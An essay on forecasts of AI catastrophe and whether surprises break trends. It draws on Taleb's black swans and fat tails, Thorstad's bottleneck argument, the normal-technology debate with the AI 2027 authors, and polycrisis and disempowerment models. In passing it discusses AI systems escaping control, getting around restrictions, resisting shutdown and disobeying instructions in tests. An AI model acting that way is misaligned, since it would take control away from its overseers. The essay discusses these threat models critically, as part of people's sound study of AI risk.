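# Forecasts of AI catastrophe, the charge of structural blindness, and how to test the claim that a surprise will break a trend

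## What is a trend break, and what is a black swan?

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a prediction that artificial intelligence will cause civilisation-wide harm, up to human extinction. Such forecasts come mostly from AI researchers and philosophers, and sometimes from the heads of AI companies. Some forecasters, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue from a theory of how very capable systems would behave. Others write scenarios with specific dates, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo does, or state a probability, as the philosopher Toby Ord does.

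The charge of structural blindness is that forecasts of AI catastrophe are built in a way that leaves out whatever would change their conclusion. The forecasters answer that their critics mistake a good record for safety. Both sides are arguing about whether a pattern that has held so far will continue, and whether anyone can know in advance that it won't.

An old philosophical example of this is the chicken in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, turned the chicken into a turkey that is killed just before Thanksgiving. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb 2008), humans feed the turkey for 1,000 days, and each day adds "statistical significance" to its view that they care about its welfare, until the surprise on day 1,001.

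Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes and no failures at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A turkey that used this rule would be most confident of being fed again on the last evening of its life. Its estimate would rise from two in three after the first feeding to 1,001 in 1,002, or about 99.9%, after the thousandth and last.

Russell and Taleb draw different lessons. In *On Induction*, the chapter with the chicken example, Russell holds that repetition can make the next case more probable, though never certain, and that probability is always relative to the data one has. A man who has seen many swans, all white, can soundly argue that all swans are probably white. The existence of black swans in Australia doesn't show that he reasoned badly. If he had also known that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he would have reached a different answer.

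Taleb is harsher in *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, the chapter of *The Black Swan* that tells the turkey's story at length. He says the record may be worse than useless, because the turkey feels safest when the danger is greatest.

The two positions are closer than their tone suggests. A thousand feedings are decent evidence of what the farmer does on an ordinary day but almost no evidence of why he does it, and what happens on day 1,001 depends on why. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Black Swan* makes the same point with a bet. Someone in sunny California collects $1 from a friend for every dry day and pays out $1,000 for every wet one. The bet makes money for months, and anyone who judges by results will back the person collecting the dollars. But it loses money overall if it rains more often than about once in 1,000 days, which it certainly does in California.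 One has to know something about the weather to see this, because the winnings so far don't show it.

### Level, growth rate and process

A *trend* is a regular pattern in a measured series, such as a steady doubling time, that a forecaster extends into the future. A *trend break*, also called a structural break, is a lasting change in the series' level or growth rate. An invented example shows the difference between a change in level and a change in growth rate. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every year, and something happens to it in year 5.

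| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Level changes | 80 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Growth rate changes | 80 | 120 | 180 | 270 | 405 |
| One odd year, no break | 80 | 320 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |

When the level changes, the series jumps once and then doubles every year as before. Each later value is twice its value on the old trend, so the whole series has moved forward by a year. When the growth rate changes (here from 100% a year to 50%), the first miss is small. The value in year 5 is three quarters of what was expected, which a forecaster might mistake for noise. By year 8 the series is at less than a third of the old trend, and the gap keeps widening.

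The last row shows why the word "lasting" matters. In year 5 it is identical to the row with the level change, so nobody with only the numbers up to that year can tell which is which.

A *regime change* is a change in the process that produces the data, so that relations learned before it no longer hold. A trend can break without a regime change, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The farmer meant to slaughter the turkey from the start, so one unchanged plan produced both the thousand feedings and the killing that ended them. Russell gives another example, in which a large body could hit the earth and stop its rotation. This would end the series of sunrises without violating the laws of motion.

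The reverse also happens, when the process changes but the series follows its old pattern for a while. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from air crashes. A curve fitted to the death tolls of all crashes up to 2 March 1974 suggested that the worst possible accident would kill roughly 200 people. The next day Turkish Airlines Flight 981 crashed and killed 346, about twice the toll of the worst accident before it. Airlines had begun to fly wide-body aircraft in 1970, and these carried about twice as many passengers as older models. The regime change therefore came several years before the break in the series. An analyst had reason to expect such a toll from the seating capacity of the new aircraft, but not from the list of past crashes.

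### Black swans and grey swans

Unlike a trend break, which is a change in a series of numbers, a *black swan* is defined partly by how people see the event. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, sets three conditions: nothing in the past convincingly points to the event's possibility, its impact is extreme, and people make up explanations afterward that make it seem predictable.

By this definition, the event need not be bad. In *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, a historian's review of Taleb's book, Bennett (2014) notes that Taleb also counts windfalls and cases where something highly probable fails to happen. The event can also be slow. Taleb's examples include the computer, which changed society over decades without anyone noticing much from one day to the next. A slow black swan may not appear as a sharp break in any series.

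Whether an event meets the first condition depends on the observer, because Taleb holds that a black swan exists only relative to someone's expectations. The killing is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. In a footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue in its later edition, Taleb applies this to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He also writes there that the most severe mistake readers make with the idea is to look for an "objective" black swan, one that would be the same for every observer.

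This also explains how an event can stop being a black swan while remaining just as rare. A *grey swan* is an extreme event of a kind people know about in advance, though they don't know when it will happen or how large it will be. Taleb's *Glossary* lists earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes, which people can take into account to some degree but not calculate precisely. They belong to domains with fat tails, where rare extremes dominate the totals. Governments and newspapers mislabelled the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan. As De Marzo and colleagues point out, several studies had warned that a new virus could spread, and so had Taleb.

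Taleb himself classifies market crashes in two ways. His prologue lists the crash of 1987 among the events that follow black swan dynamics, while his glossary calls stock market crashes grey swans. Both can be right, because whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. A trader who knew the history of panics would have known that this kind of thing might happen, unlike one who relied on a few good years and a bell curve.

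De Marzo and colleagues try to replace this kind of judgement with a measurement. They estimate from the record how large an event of a given type could possibly be, and then compute

blackness = (new event − old record) / (estimated ceiling − old record).

An event that scores below 0 is smaller than one already on record, and they call it white. An event between 0 and 1 sets a record but stays under the ceiling, and is grey. An event above 1 exceeds the ceiling and is black. Flight 981 is the blackest of the ten events they score, and the 1987 crash is grey. The First World War is black, but the Second is grey because the First had already shown how deadly a war between states could be.

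The formula assumes an observer who knows the past sizes of such events, fits the curve correctly and knows nothing else, so it only looks like the objective black swan that Taleb warned against. The scores make sense for that observer, but we can learn little from them about how surprising an event would be to an engineer at an aircraft maker.

The choice of observer also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a process which never changes can produce only grey swans, so every black swan requires a jump in the ceiling, which is a regime change. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that the usual view, which traces black swans to a changing and unpredictable environment, is incomplete. They argue that rare, high-risk events can also surprise people in an unchanging environment if people misjudge how likely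 such events are or how much they matter. De Marzo and colleagues assume an observer who reads the record correctly, while Lee, Park and colleagues allow for one who misreads it. Real observers often do misread it, so a terrible shock is not by itself evidence that the world had changed.

### Which series, and who is watching?

A single event can break one trend and leave another untouched. One of the ten events that De Marzo and colleagues score is the career of the footballer Lionel Messi, who had 455 goals in the Spanish league in their data, against 268 for the previous record holder, Telmo Zarra. Measured by total goals, Messi is a black swan. But by their figures, both men scored about 0.9 goals per match over the same number of seasons, and Messi had more matches to score in because the league had grown. He broke the pattern in total goals but not in goals per match, so a claim that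 he "broke the pattern" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

In AI, the two series that matter most are capability and reliability. Suppose the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling on schedule, while the rate of serious failures falls because developers keep fixing what goes wrong. Then one system becomes capable enough to get around its restrictions. The capability trend has continued, and by continuing it has broken the reliability trend. One forecaster who said "the trend will continue" and another who said "the trend will break" could both be right about that year, so a claim of a break has to name its series before anyone can check it.

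Three claims about AI's future need this treatment. The first is that AI will suddenly escape human control. This claim isn't yet tied to a data series, but its defenders could choose the yearly number of systems that people tried and permanently failed to shut down. That number has always been zero, which makes the series look much like the turkey's. We would expect a long run of zeros if the danger is imaginary, but also if it depends on a level of capability that no system has reached yet.

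The second claim is that AI progress will hit a wall. This would be a break in the capability trend itself, which people who expect an escape usually extend. The claim still needs a measure of capability and a prediction of whether growth will stop or only slow. The choice of measure matters because scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must flatten as they approach it, even if AI keeps improving.

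The third claim is that an unforeseen discovery will remove the danger. One could tie it to a data series, such as the share of test runs in which AI systems disobey their instructions, which would have to fall to almost zero and stay there. But if "unforeseen" means that nobody can say what the discovery would be, when it should come or what would show that it had come, then no observation could count against the claim, and it is hard to call it a forecast.

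Each of these events would surprise different people. An escape from control would be a black swan for someone who had looked only at the reliability record, but at most a grey swan for Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that it is coming. A wall would surprise people who had planned their lives around the doubling time, but not those who had predicted one all along.

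## Why are forecasters of AI catastrophe accused of structural blindness?

"Structural blindness" isn't an established technical term, and people who accuse forecasters of it can mean three things. They may mean that forecasters leave out the social and material world in which AI develops, such as chip factories, power stations, investors and regulators. They may mean that forecasters extend a trend from inside one paradigm (a field's shared theories, methods and standard examples) and so can't foresee the idea that will replace that paradigm. This worry draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Or they may mean that the theory behind the forecasts can fit any evidence, so that calm years and alarming years both seem to confirm it.

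The complaint about missing chips and regulators is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the forecasts and see what is in them.

### What 81 papers leave out

In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for publications that combine AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, 45 of which were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 papers, then read those papers and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers and filled in a shared coding sheet.

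They asked how the papers define AI and connect it to existential risk, how they handle time and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions they discuss on the way to an AI that nobody controls. They write that "almost no contribution" does justice to any of these conditions. Most of the papers treat AI as an agent that develops by itself and whose capabilities keep rising. None starts from the struggle between states over chips, the possibility of a financial bubble, or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few companies.

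Many of the same papers often give numerical forecasts. Several cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one author puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures give an impression of precision and turn authors into "experts" on the future.

This is decent evidence about the literature reviewed, but weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. The reviewers included only peer-reviewed papers in two indexes, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The most detailed forecasters also publish elsewhere. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, appeared on a website in April 2025, without peer review and about six months after the reviewers' search.

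The 81 papers also include some that aren't forecasts, such as one on how to deal with the possible suffering of AI systems and another proposing human rights as a basis for regulating AI. Leaving power stations out of a paper on AI suffering is hardly a defect.

The coding is interpretive too. Bareis and colleagues report "almost no contribution" rather than a count, and another reader might disagree about which papers adequately address a condition and which only mention it. The team has published the full list of papers, so others could code them again.

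Bareis and colleagues also conclude more than their finding supports. They call the futures in this literature "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. But a paper's failure to discuss electricity is not evidence about whether there will be enough of it. A critic who infers from an omission that a catastrophe won't happen has to show that the omitted factor would prevent it. One of the few exceptions among their 81 papers contains an argument of this kind.

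### The bottleneck argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such a rise would require extraordinary growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such curves to a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of world population and reached an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

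His bottleneck argument is about the slowest step. Improving AI takes many kinds of work, and if even one of them resists being sped up, it limits the whole. Suppose AI speeds up the tasks that take a share p of the total time, by a factor of s, and the other tasks take as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is nine tenths and AI does those tasks 10 times faster, the whole process is about 5.3 times faster. If AI does them 100 times faster, the whole process is about 9.2 times faster. Even if they take no time, the whole process is only 10 times faster, because the last tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad suggests that the last tenth might include mining key materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

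He adds that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Over the same period, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry made up for this by enormously increasing staff and spending. If AI research goes the same way, each round of self-improvement will take more resources than the last.

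This is a good reason to doubt an explosion that ends in infinity, but a weaker reason to relax. The formula limits the speed of progress without limiting how far it can get, and a research programme that runs 10 times faster still does ten years of work in one.

Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on the choice of measure. He cites a survey of fields such as chess and Go, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The survey measured chess performance by Elo rating, a scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that AI is improving "fast" has to specify the measure, as does anyone who claims a break in a trend.

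Some defenders of an intelligence explosion do include the constraint. Bostrom's formula divides the effort that goes into improving AI by "recalcitrance", which is how much effort each further gain requires. Thorstad notes that other models of explosive growth include diminishing research productivity. Bareis and colleagues, summarising Thorstad, write that most scholars of existential risk fail to consider such limits. That may be true of most of the papers they read, but it's odd to call Bostrom blind to a term in his own formula. The dispute with him is over how large recalcitrance will be.

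Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis owe us strong evidence and haven't supplied it. He doesn't claim that such an explosion is physically impossible. His criticism also doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. A system that was somewhat better than people at hacking and planning might be able to do terrible damage if it could run in thousands of copies, even if it wasn't a thousand times more intelligent than a human.

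### Slow diffusion

Thorstad asks how fast AI can improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this matters less than people suppose. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which sometimes happens only after laws and organisations have changed. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in invention needn't cause a sudden jump in effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big effects to take decades.

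The critics' main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely appeared in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, reorganised the work, and changed their hiring and training.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

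Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They don't predict that progress will stall. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that readers who warmed to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them may have misunderstood it. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't count against their view.

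An obvious worry about the critics' precedents is that people did the adapting in all of them, since technologies like electric motors couldn't redesign the factory themselves. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presses this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. It thinks the resulting systems would be capable enough to make the critics' speed limits irrelevant.

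Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. For example, even an excellent drug designed by an AI still has to go through a trial. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

In November 2025, the two camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave broadly like a normal technology. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This second agreement is significant because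 it identifies an observation that would count against the normal-technology view, which had seemed compatible with breakthroughs.

The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn through a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* argues that automating AI research could be enough to produce it.

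Writers in 2026 are still arguing about that loop. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March, argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of data could also slow progress. On the other side, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's AI progressed from writing short snippets of code to writing and editing entire files, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

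Anthropic sees this process directly, though it also has a commercial interest in how powerful its products look. Partial automation doesn't tell us much about which camp is right, because both agreed in their joint essay that when AI takes over one part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck and progress speeds up only moderately. To tell which is right, we would need to see what happens when few human tasks remain.

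### Forecasts that include society

Some accounts of AI catastrophe deal almost entirely with the things Bareis and colleagues found missing. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) leaves out the usual elements of a takeover story. He assumes power stays spread among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He then asks whether AI could still cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

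In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, large-scale accidents and lost wages. These harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

Problems might interact if, for example, someone released an engineered virus while a cyberattack had shut down hospitals and fake news had taught people to ignore health warnings. Each would make the others harder to deal with.

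Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside the ways AI could help, such as by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. So we can't judge from his paper how likely a polycrisis is. But it does show that a theory of catastrophe can be based on institutions and economics, without an intelligence explosion.

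Gradual disempowerment is a related but less dramatic model. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions can keep running with less and less reason to do what people want. No single decision hands over control, and each step may look sensible to the firm or ministry that takes it. Bales, too, thinks people concerned about takeover should take this kind of systemic disempowerment seriously.

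Adding social structure to a forecast of AI catastrophe can make the forecast gloomier. Critics who complain that it is missing tend to assume that it would act as a brake, but in the polycrisis and gradual disempowerment models it causes the damage. If a firm that refuses to replace its staff with AI loses to a firm that replaces them, competition speeds up the outcome that the forecaster fears.

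The best-known scenarios do model compute and geopolitics. *AI 2027* came with a separate forecast of computing power, and a race between the United States and China drives much of its plot. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and that in 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think should happen instead. In that scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as intended. Kokotajlo's team calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy proposal by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. He discussed the method on a Lawfare podcast.

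One can think both scenarios are far-fetched, and detail certainly doesn't make a story true. But politics is plainly in them.

### Are the critics turkeys?

Forecasters of catastrophe answer that their critics reason like the turkey when they assume that AI will stay under control and take decades to spread because past technologies did.

The comparison with the turkey is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. The turkey knew only that food kept coming, while they explain why AI spreads slowly. Firms must reorganise, much of what workers know isn't written down, regulators demand tests, and mistakes in hospitals or on roads kill people. These causes would slow AI even if electricity had spread quickly.

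Still, people learned how strong these causes are from technologies that couldn't do the reorganising themselves. If AI can eventually learn an office's unwritten habits and redesign its procedures, that would be a regime change, and the old relation between invention and diffusion might not hold. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be "pretty much like the world in 2025". That's a reasonable default for two years, but they accept in the joint essay that it would be a poor guide to a world with strong AGI.

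Thorstad is harder to accuse. He argues that rapid growth usually flattens, which he bases on many series rather than one, and he gives physical reasons for it. If anything, he turns the turkey example against the other side, since somebody who has watched AI improve for years and extends the curve to superintelligence is also trusting a good record, though one of progress rather than safety.

Bareis and colleagues are the most open to this criticism, because they treat gaps in the papers as reasons to doubt the danger. A turkey could prove that every warning about the farmer was badly argued and still know nothing about the farmer's plans.

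### When does an omission matter?

Every forecast leaves out almost everything, so listing missing factors isn't enough to fault one. An omission weakens a forecast only if including the missing factor, at a realistic size, would change its conclusion.

In an invented example, a forecaster measures AI capability by an index that stands at 1 today and doubles every year. They believe AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe when the index reaches 128, seven doublings away. A critic points out that they have ignored the supply of electricity.

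The shortage could work in different ways. New power stations might take so long to build that the doubling time rises from one year to two after year 3. Or there might be a ceiling that the index can never pass, with growth slowing as the remaining room shrinks. (This is the S-shaped logistic curve.)

| Effect of the power shortage | When the index reaches 128 |
|---|---|
| None | after 7 years |
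| Doubling time rises to two years after year 3 | after 11 years |
| Ceiling at 1,000 | after about 7.2 years |
| Ceiling at 150 | after about 9.8 years |
| Ceiling at 100 | never |

In every row, the critic is right that the forecaster left something out, but only the ceiling at 100 prevents the catastrophe. A ceiling at 1,000 delays it by about ten weeks. Nobody disputes that growth must end somewhere, so a critic has to argue that it will end below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and that takes some view of where that level is. Thorstad's arguments lower the odds of growth over many orders of magnitude, but they don't establish whether the danger begins after many orders of magnitude or after one.

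Whether a delay matters depends on what the forecaster claimed. A prediction of catastrophe within ten years is wrong if the index takes 11 years to reach 128. One of the philosophers in the Bareis review argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and a four-year delay barely affects that claim.

By November 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. They still thought it more likely than not that AI companies would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade.

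A delay can change the outcome, though. Suppose researchers need nine years to learn how to control such systems. If the index reaches 128 after 7 years, they are two years late. If the power shortage delays that to year 11, they finish two years early, and the catastrophe may not happen. But the delay helps only if the safety work doesn't slow down too. If that work needs the same scarce electricity and takes twice as long after year 3, the researchers finish in year 15, four years late.

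Leaving politics out of a forecast is a more serious omission than leaving out chips. A shortage of chips or power slows everyone who needs them, often including people working on safety, whereas a treaty can slow the dangerous work and leave the protective work alone. That is how *AI 2040* reaches a different ending from *AI 2027*, which the same team wrote. A forecaster who says that catastrophe is coming whatever governments do, but has never modelled what governments might do, has left out something that could reverse the conclusion.

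The same test applies to slow diffusion. If the feared harm comes from millions of firms handing decisions to AI, the speed of adoption determines how quickly the danger grows, and a forecast that leaves it out has a serious flaw. But if the harm starts inside an AI company, with a system few outsiders have used, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet in the joint essay they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. The two statements are consistent if "deployment" includes a company's use of AI on its own research. But then the relevant speed limit is the one inside that company, and electrification provides little evidence of how strong that limit is.

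## What does Taleb's theory say can and cannot be forecast?

The turkey is one example from a larger theory about when the past is a good guide to the future. Taleb divides the world into two imaginary countries. In *Mediocristan*, no single case changes the total much. Adding the heaviest person on earth to a sample of 1,000 people hardly affects their combined weight. In *Extremistan*, one case can outweigh all the rest. If Bill Gates joins the same sample, he holds nearly all of its wealth.

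Statisticians describe this difference in terms of the *tails* of a distribution, the parts that cover extreme values. Mediocristan has thin tails and Extremistan has fat ones. Taleb illustrates thin tails with life expectancy, where the older someone is, the fewer additional years they can expect. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live to about 79. A woman who reaches 79 can expect another 10 years, and one who reaches 90 can expect another 4.7.

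In a fat-tailed distribution, the higher the threshold an event passes, the further beyond it the event goes on average. In Taleb's market data, losses worse than 5 units average about 8 units, losses worse than 50 average about 80, and losses worse than 100 average 250. He applies the same reasoning to war, and so says there is no "typical" war. A war that kills more than 5 million people should be expected to kill 10 million or more, and one that kills more than 500 million, a billion or more.

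Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, defines thin and fat tails by the ratio of the average size of all cases above a threshold K to K itself. The tail is thin if this ratio approaches 1 as K grows, and fat if it stays above 1 however large K gets.

### The fourth quadrant

Whether fat tails cause trouble also depends on the decision someone faces. In some decisions, such as a bet on who wins a football match, it only matters whether an event happens. In others, its size matters too, as it does for an insurer who pays for damage. Combining these two kinds of decision with thin and fat tails gives four quadrants.

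| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it happens matters | First quadrant: statistics work very well | Second quadrant: known difficulties, but few real decisions are this simple |
| Size matters too | Third quadrant: statistics work surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: statistical forecasts are unreliable |

Taleb calls the fourth quadrant the domain of the black swan. He advises people not to base decisions there on statistical claims and, where they can, to move to the third quadrant by changing what they have at stake.

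One of Taleb's examples shows how someone can forecast correctly in the fourth quadrant and still be ruined. A fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move. Its managers predict that the average move over seven days will be less than 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In another they are six zeros and a 5. The average is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct each time, but the fund gains 2 in the first week and loses 18 in the second.

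Something similar happened to the bank Morgan Stanley. By Taleb's account, it set up a trade in 2007 that would profit from a mild fall in the property market and lose heavily from a severe one. The bank was right that the market would fall, but the fall was severe and it lost $10 billion.

### Why probability is not expected harm

Let X be the harm a disaster does, and let P_K be the probability that X is greater than some threshold K. It's tempting to estimate the expected harm from disasters above the threshold as K × P_K. That would be right if every such disaster did exactly K of harm, but most do more. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, give the full expression:

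expected harm above K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The integral adds up the harm beyond K in thin layers. The layer at height x counts only if the disaster is larger than x, which has probability P_x.

How much the layers add depends on how quickly P_x falls. In fat-tailed domains, the standard description of the far tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > K) = (L/K)^α

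Here L sets the scale, and α is the tail index. Doubling the threshold divides the probability by 2^α, which is 8 if α is 3 but only about 1.4 if α is 0.5. A lower α therefore means a fatter tail.

If α is greater than 1, the integral comes to K × P_K / (α − 1). Adding this to the first term gives

expected harm above K = K × P_K × α/(α − 1).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people. The table shows the correct number of expected deaths for several values of α, which is not the 100,000 you get by multiplying the two numbers. The last column is explained below.

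| α | Expected deaths from epidemics above 1 million | Ratio to K × P_K | Halving the probability multiplies the threshold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1.15 | about 767,000 | about 7.7 | 1.83 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 2 |
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 4 |

Two forecasters could agree on the 10% and differ fivefold on the expected deaths, because one thinks α is 3 and the other 1.15. We couldn't tell which of them to believe from a perfect record on questions of the form "will more than a million people die?" If α is 1 or less, the layers shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

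Thin tails don't have this problem. For the bell curve, Taleb calculates the same ratio as 1.36 at a threshold that one case in ten exceeds, 1.08 at one in a thousand and 1.06 at one in ten thousand. Multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it therefore becomes safer as events get rarer. With a Pareto tail the ratio is the same at every threshold, so the multiplication is no safer for rarer events.

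### How small errors grow

The last column of the table is about errors. Turning the Pareto formula round gives the threshold that belongs to a given probability:

K = L × P^(−1/α)

Suppose a planner prepares hospitals for the death toll they estimate has a 1% chance of being exceeded, but all their tail probabilities are half what they should be. If α is 3, the toll to prepare for is 1.26 times the planner's figure, and a reserve of a third would cover the mistake. If α is 0.5, it is four times the planner's figure. Taleb and colleagues show that when forecasters are unsure of the probability, a small, well-behaved error in it can correspond to an infinite expected error in the size of the event.

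Nobody observes α directly. In a 2008 essay, Taleb reports more than 40,000 estimates of it from samples of economic data, with an average error of more than 1. A variable with a true α of 3 could easily appear to have an α of 2. He finds that an error smaller than that average can multiply the expected losses beyond a given level by more than ten.

Uncertainty about growth rates is another source of fat tails, which matters to anyone who forecasts by extending a doubling time. A quantity that grows by 50% a year is about 58 times as large after ten years, while one that grows by 60% a year is about 110 times as large. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) examines the case where the total growth r follows an exponential distribution, so that the probability of r exceeding some value falls by a constant proportion with each equal increase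 in that value. The final quantity is e^r, which exceeds K when r exceeds the logarithm of K. The probability of this is K^(−λ), where λ is the rate at which the exponential distribution falls. This is a Pareto tail with α = λ, so thin-tailed uncertainty about growth produces fat-tailed uncertainty about the outcome.

The result depends on very fast growth being possible, however unlikely. If something puts a hard limit on r, as Thorstad thinks bottlenecks do for AI, the outcome has a limit too.

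### Knowing the domain without knowing the event

Some kinds of events in fat-tailed domains have stable, well-understood properties, even though people can't predict the individual events. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo complain that readers of *The Black Swan* miss this point. Someone can know that wars have fat tails, and roughly how fat, without knowing whether one will start next year or how many people it will kill. Taleb claims that many people foresaw the First World War but nobody foresaw its size.

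Rare events are hard to forecast partly because estimating their frequency takes so much data. For an event that happens about once every 1,000 days, Taleb suggests a record of perhaps 3,000 days. For one that happens once every 5,000 days, he suggests 15,000 or more, which is over 40 years. Estimating an average can take far more data. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo say that with a tail index of about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to make the average as reliable as 30 observations make it under a bell curve. They call variables with an index of 1 or less unforecastable because they have no finite average to estimate, and as a rule of thumb they treat anything up to 2.5 the same way.

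Most observations are also misleadingly mild. In one distribution they plot, which has a thinner tail than pandemics do, 85% of cases fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it. Someone who has lived through a typical stretch of such a process has therefore seen much less harm than its long-run average.

If nobody can say which extreme event will come or when, it makes sense to prepare for its effects. Taleb therefore recommends spare capacity, little debt and contracts that limit the possible loss. He and his colleagues like the example of the Dutch, who build their dykes for the highest seas expected under extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maxima), without needing to know when the next flood will come.

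The theory is much less useful for predicting a particular black swan, since an event that someone has reason to expect is at most a grey swan for them. The fact that surprises happen also doesn't favour one surprise over another. Taleb separates fields where the unseen extremes are mostly bad, such as banking, from those where they are mostly good, such as biotechnology. AI could plausibly be either or both. So "Taleb showed that trends break" equally supports a sudden loss of control, a sudden end to progress and a sudden discovery that makes AI safe, and therefore gives hardly any support to each.

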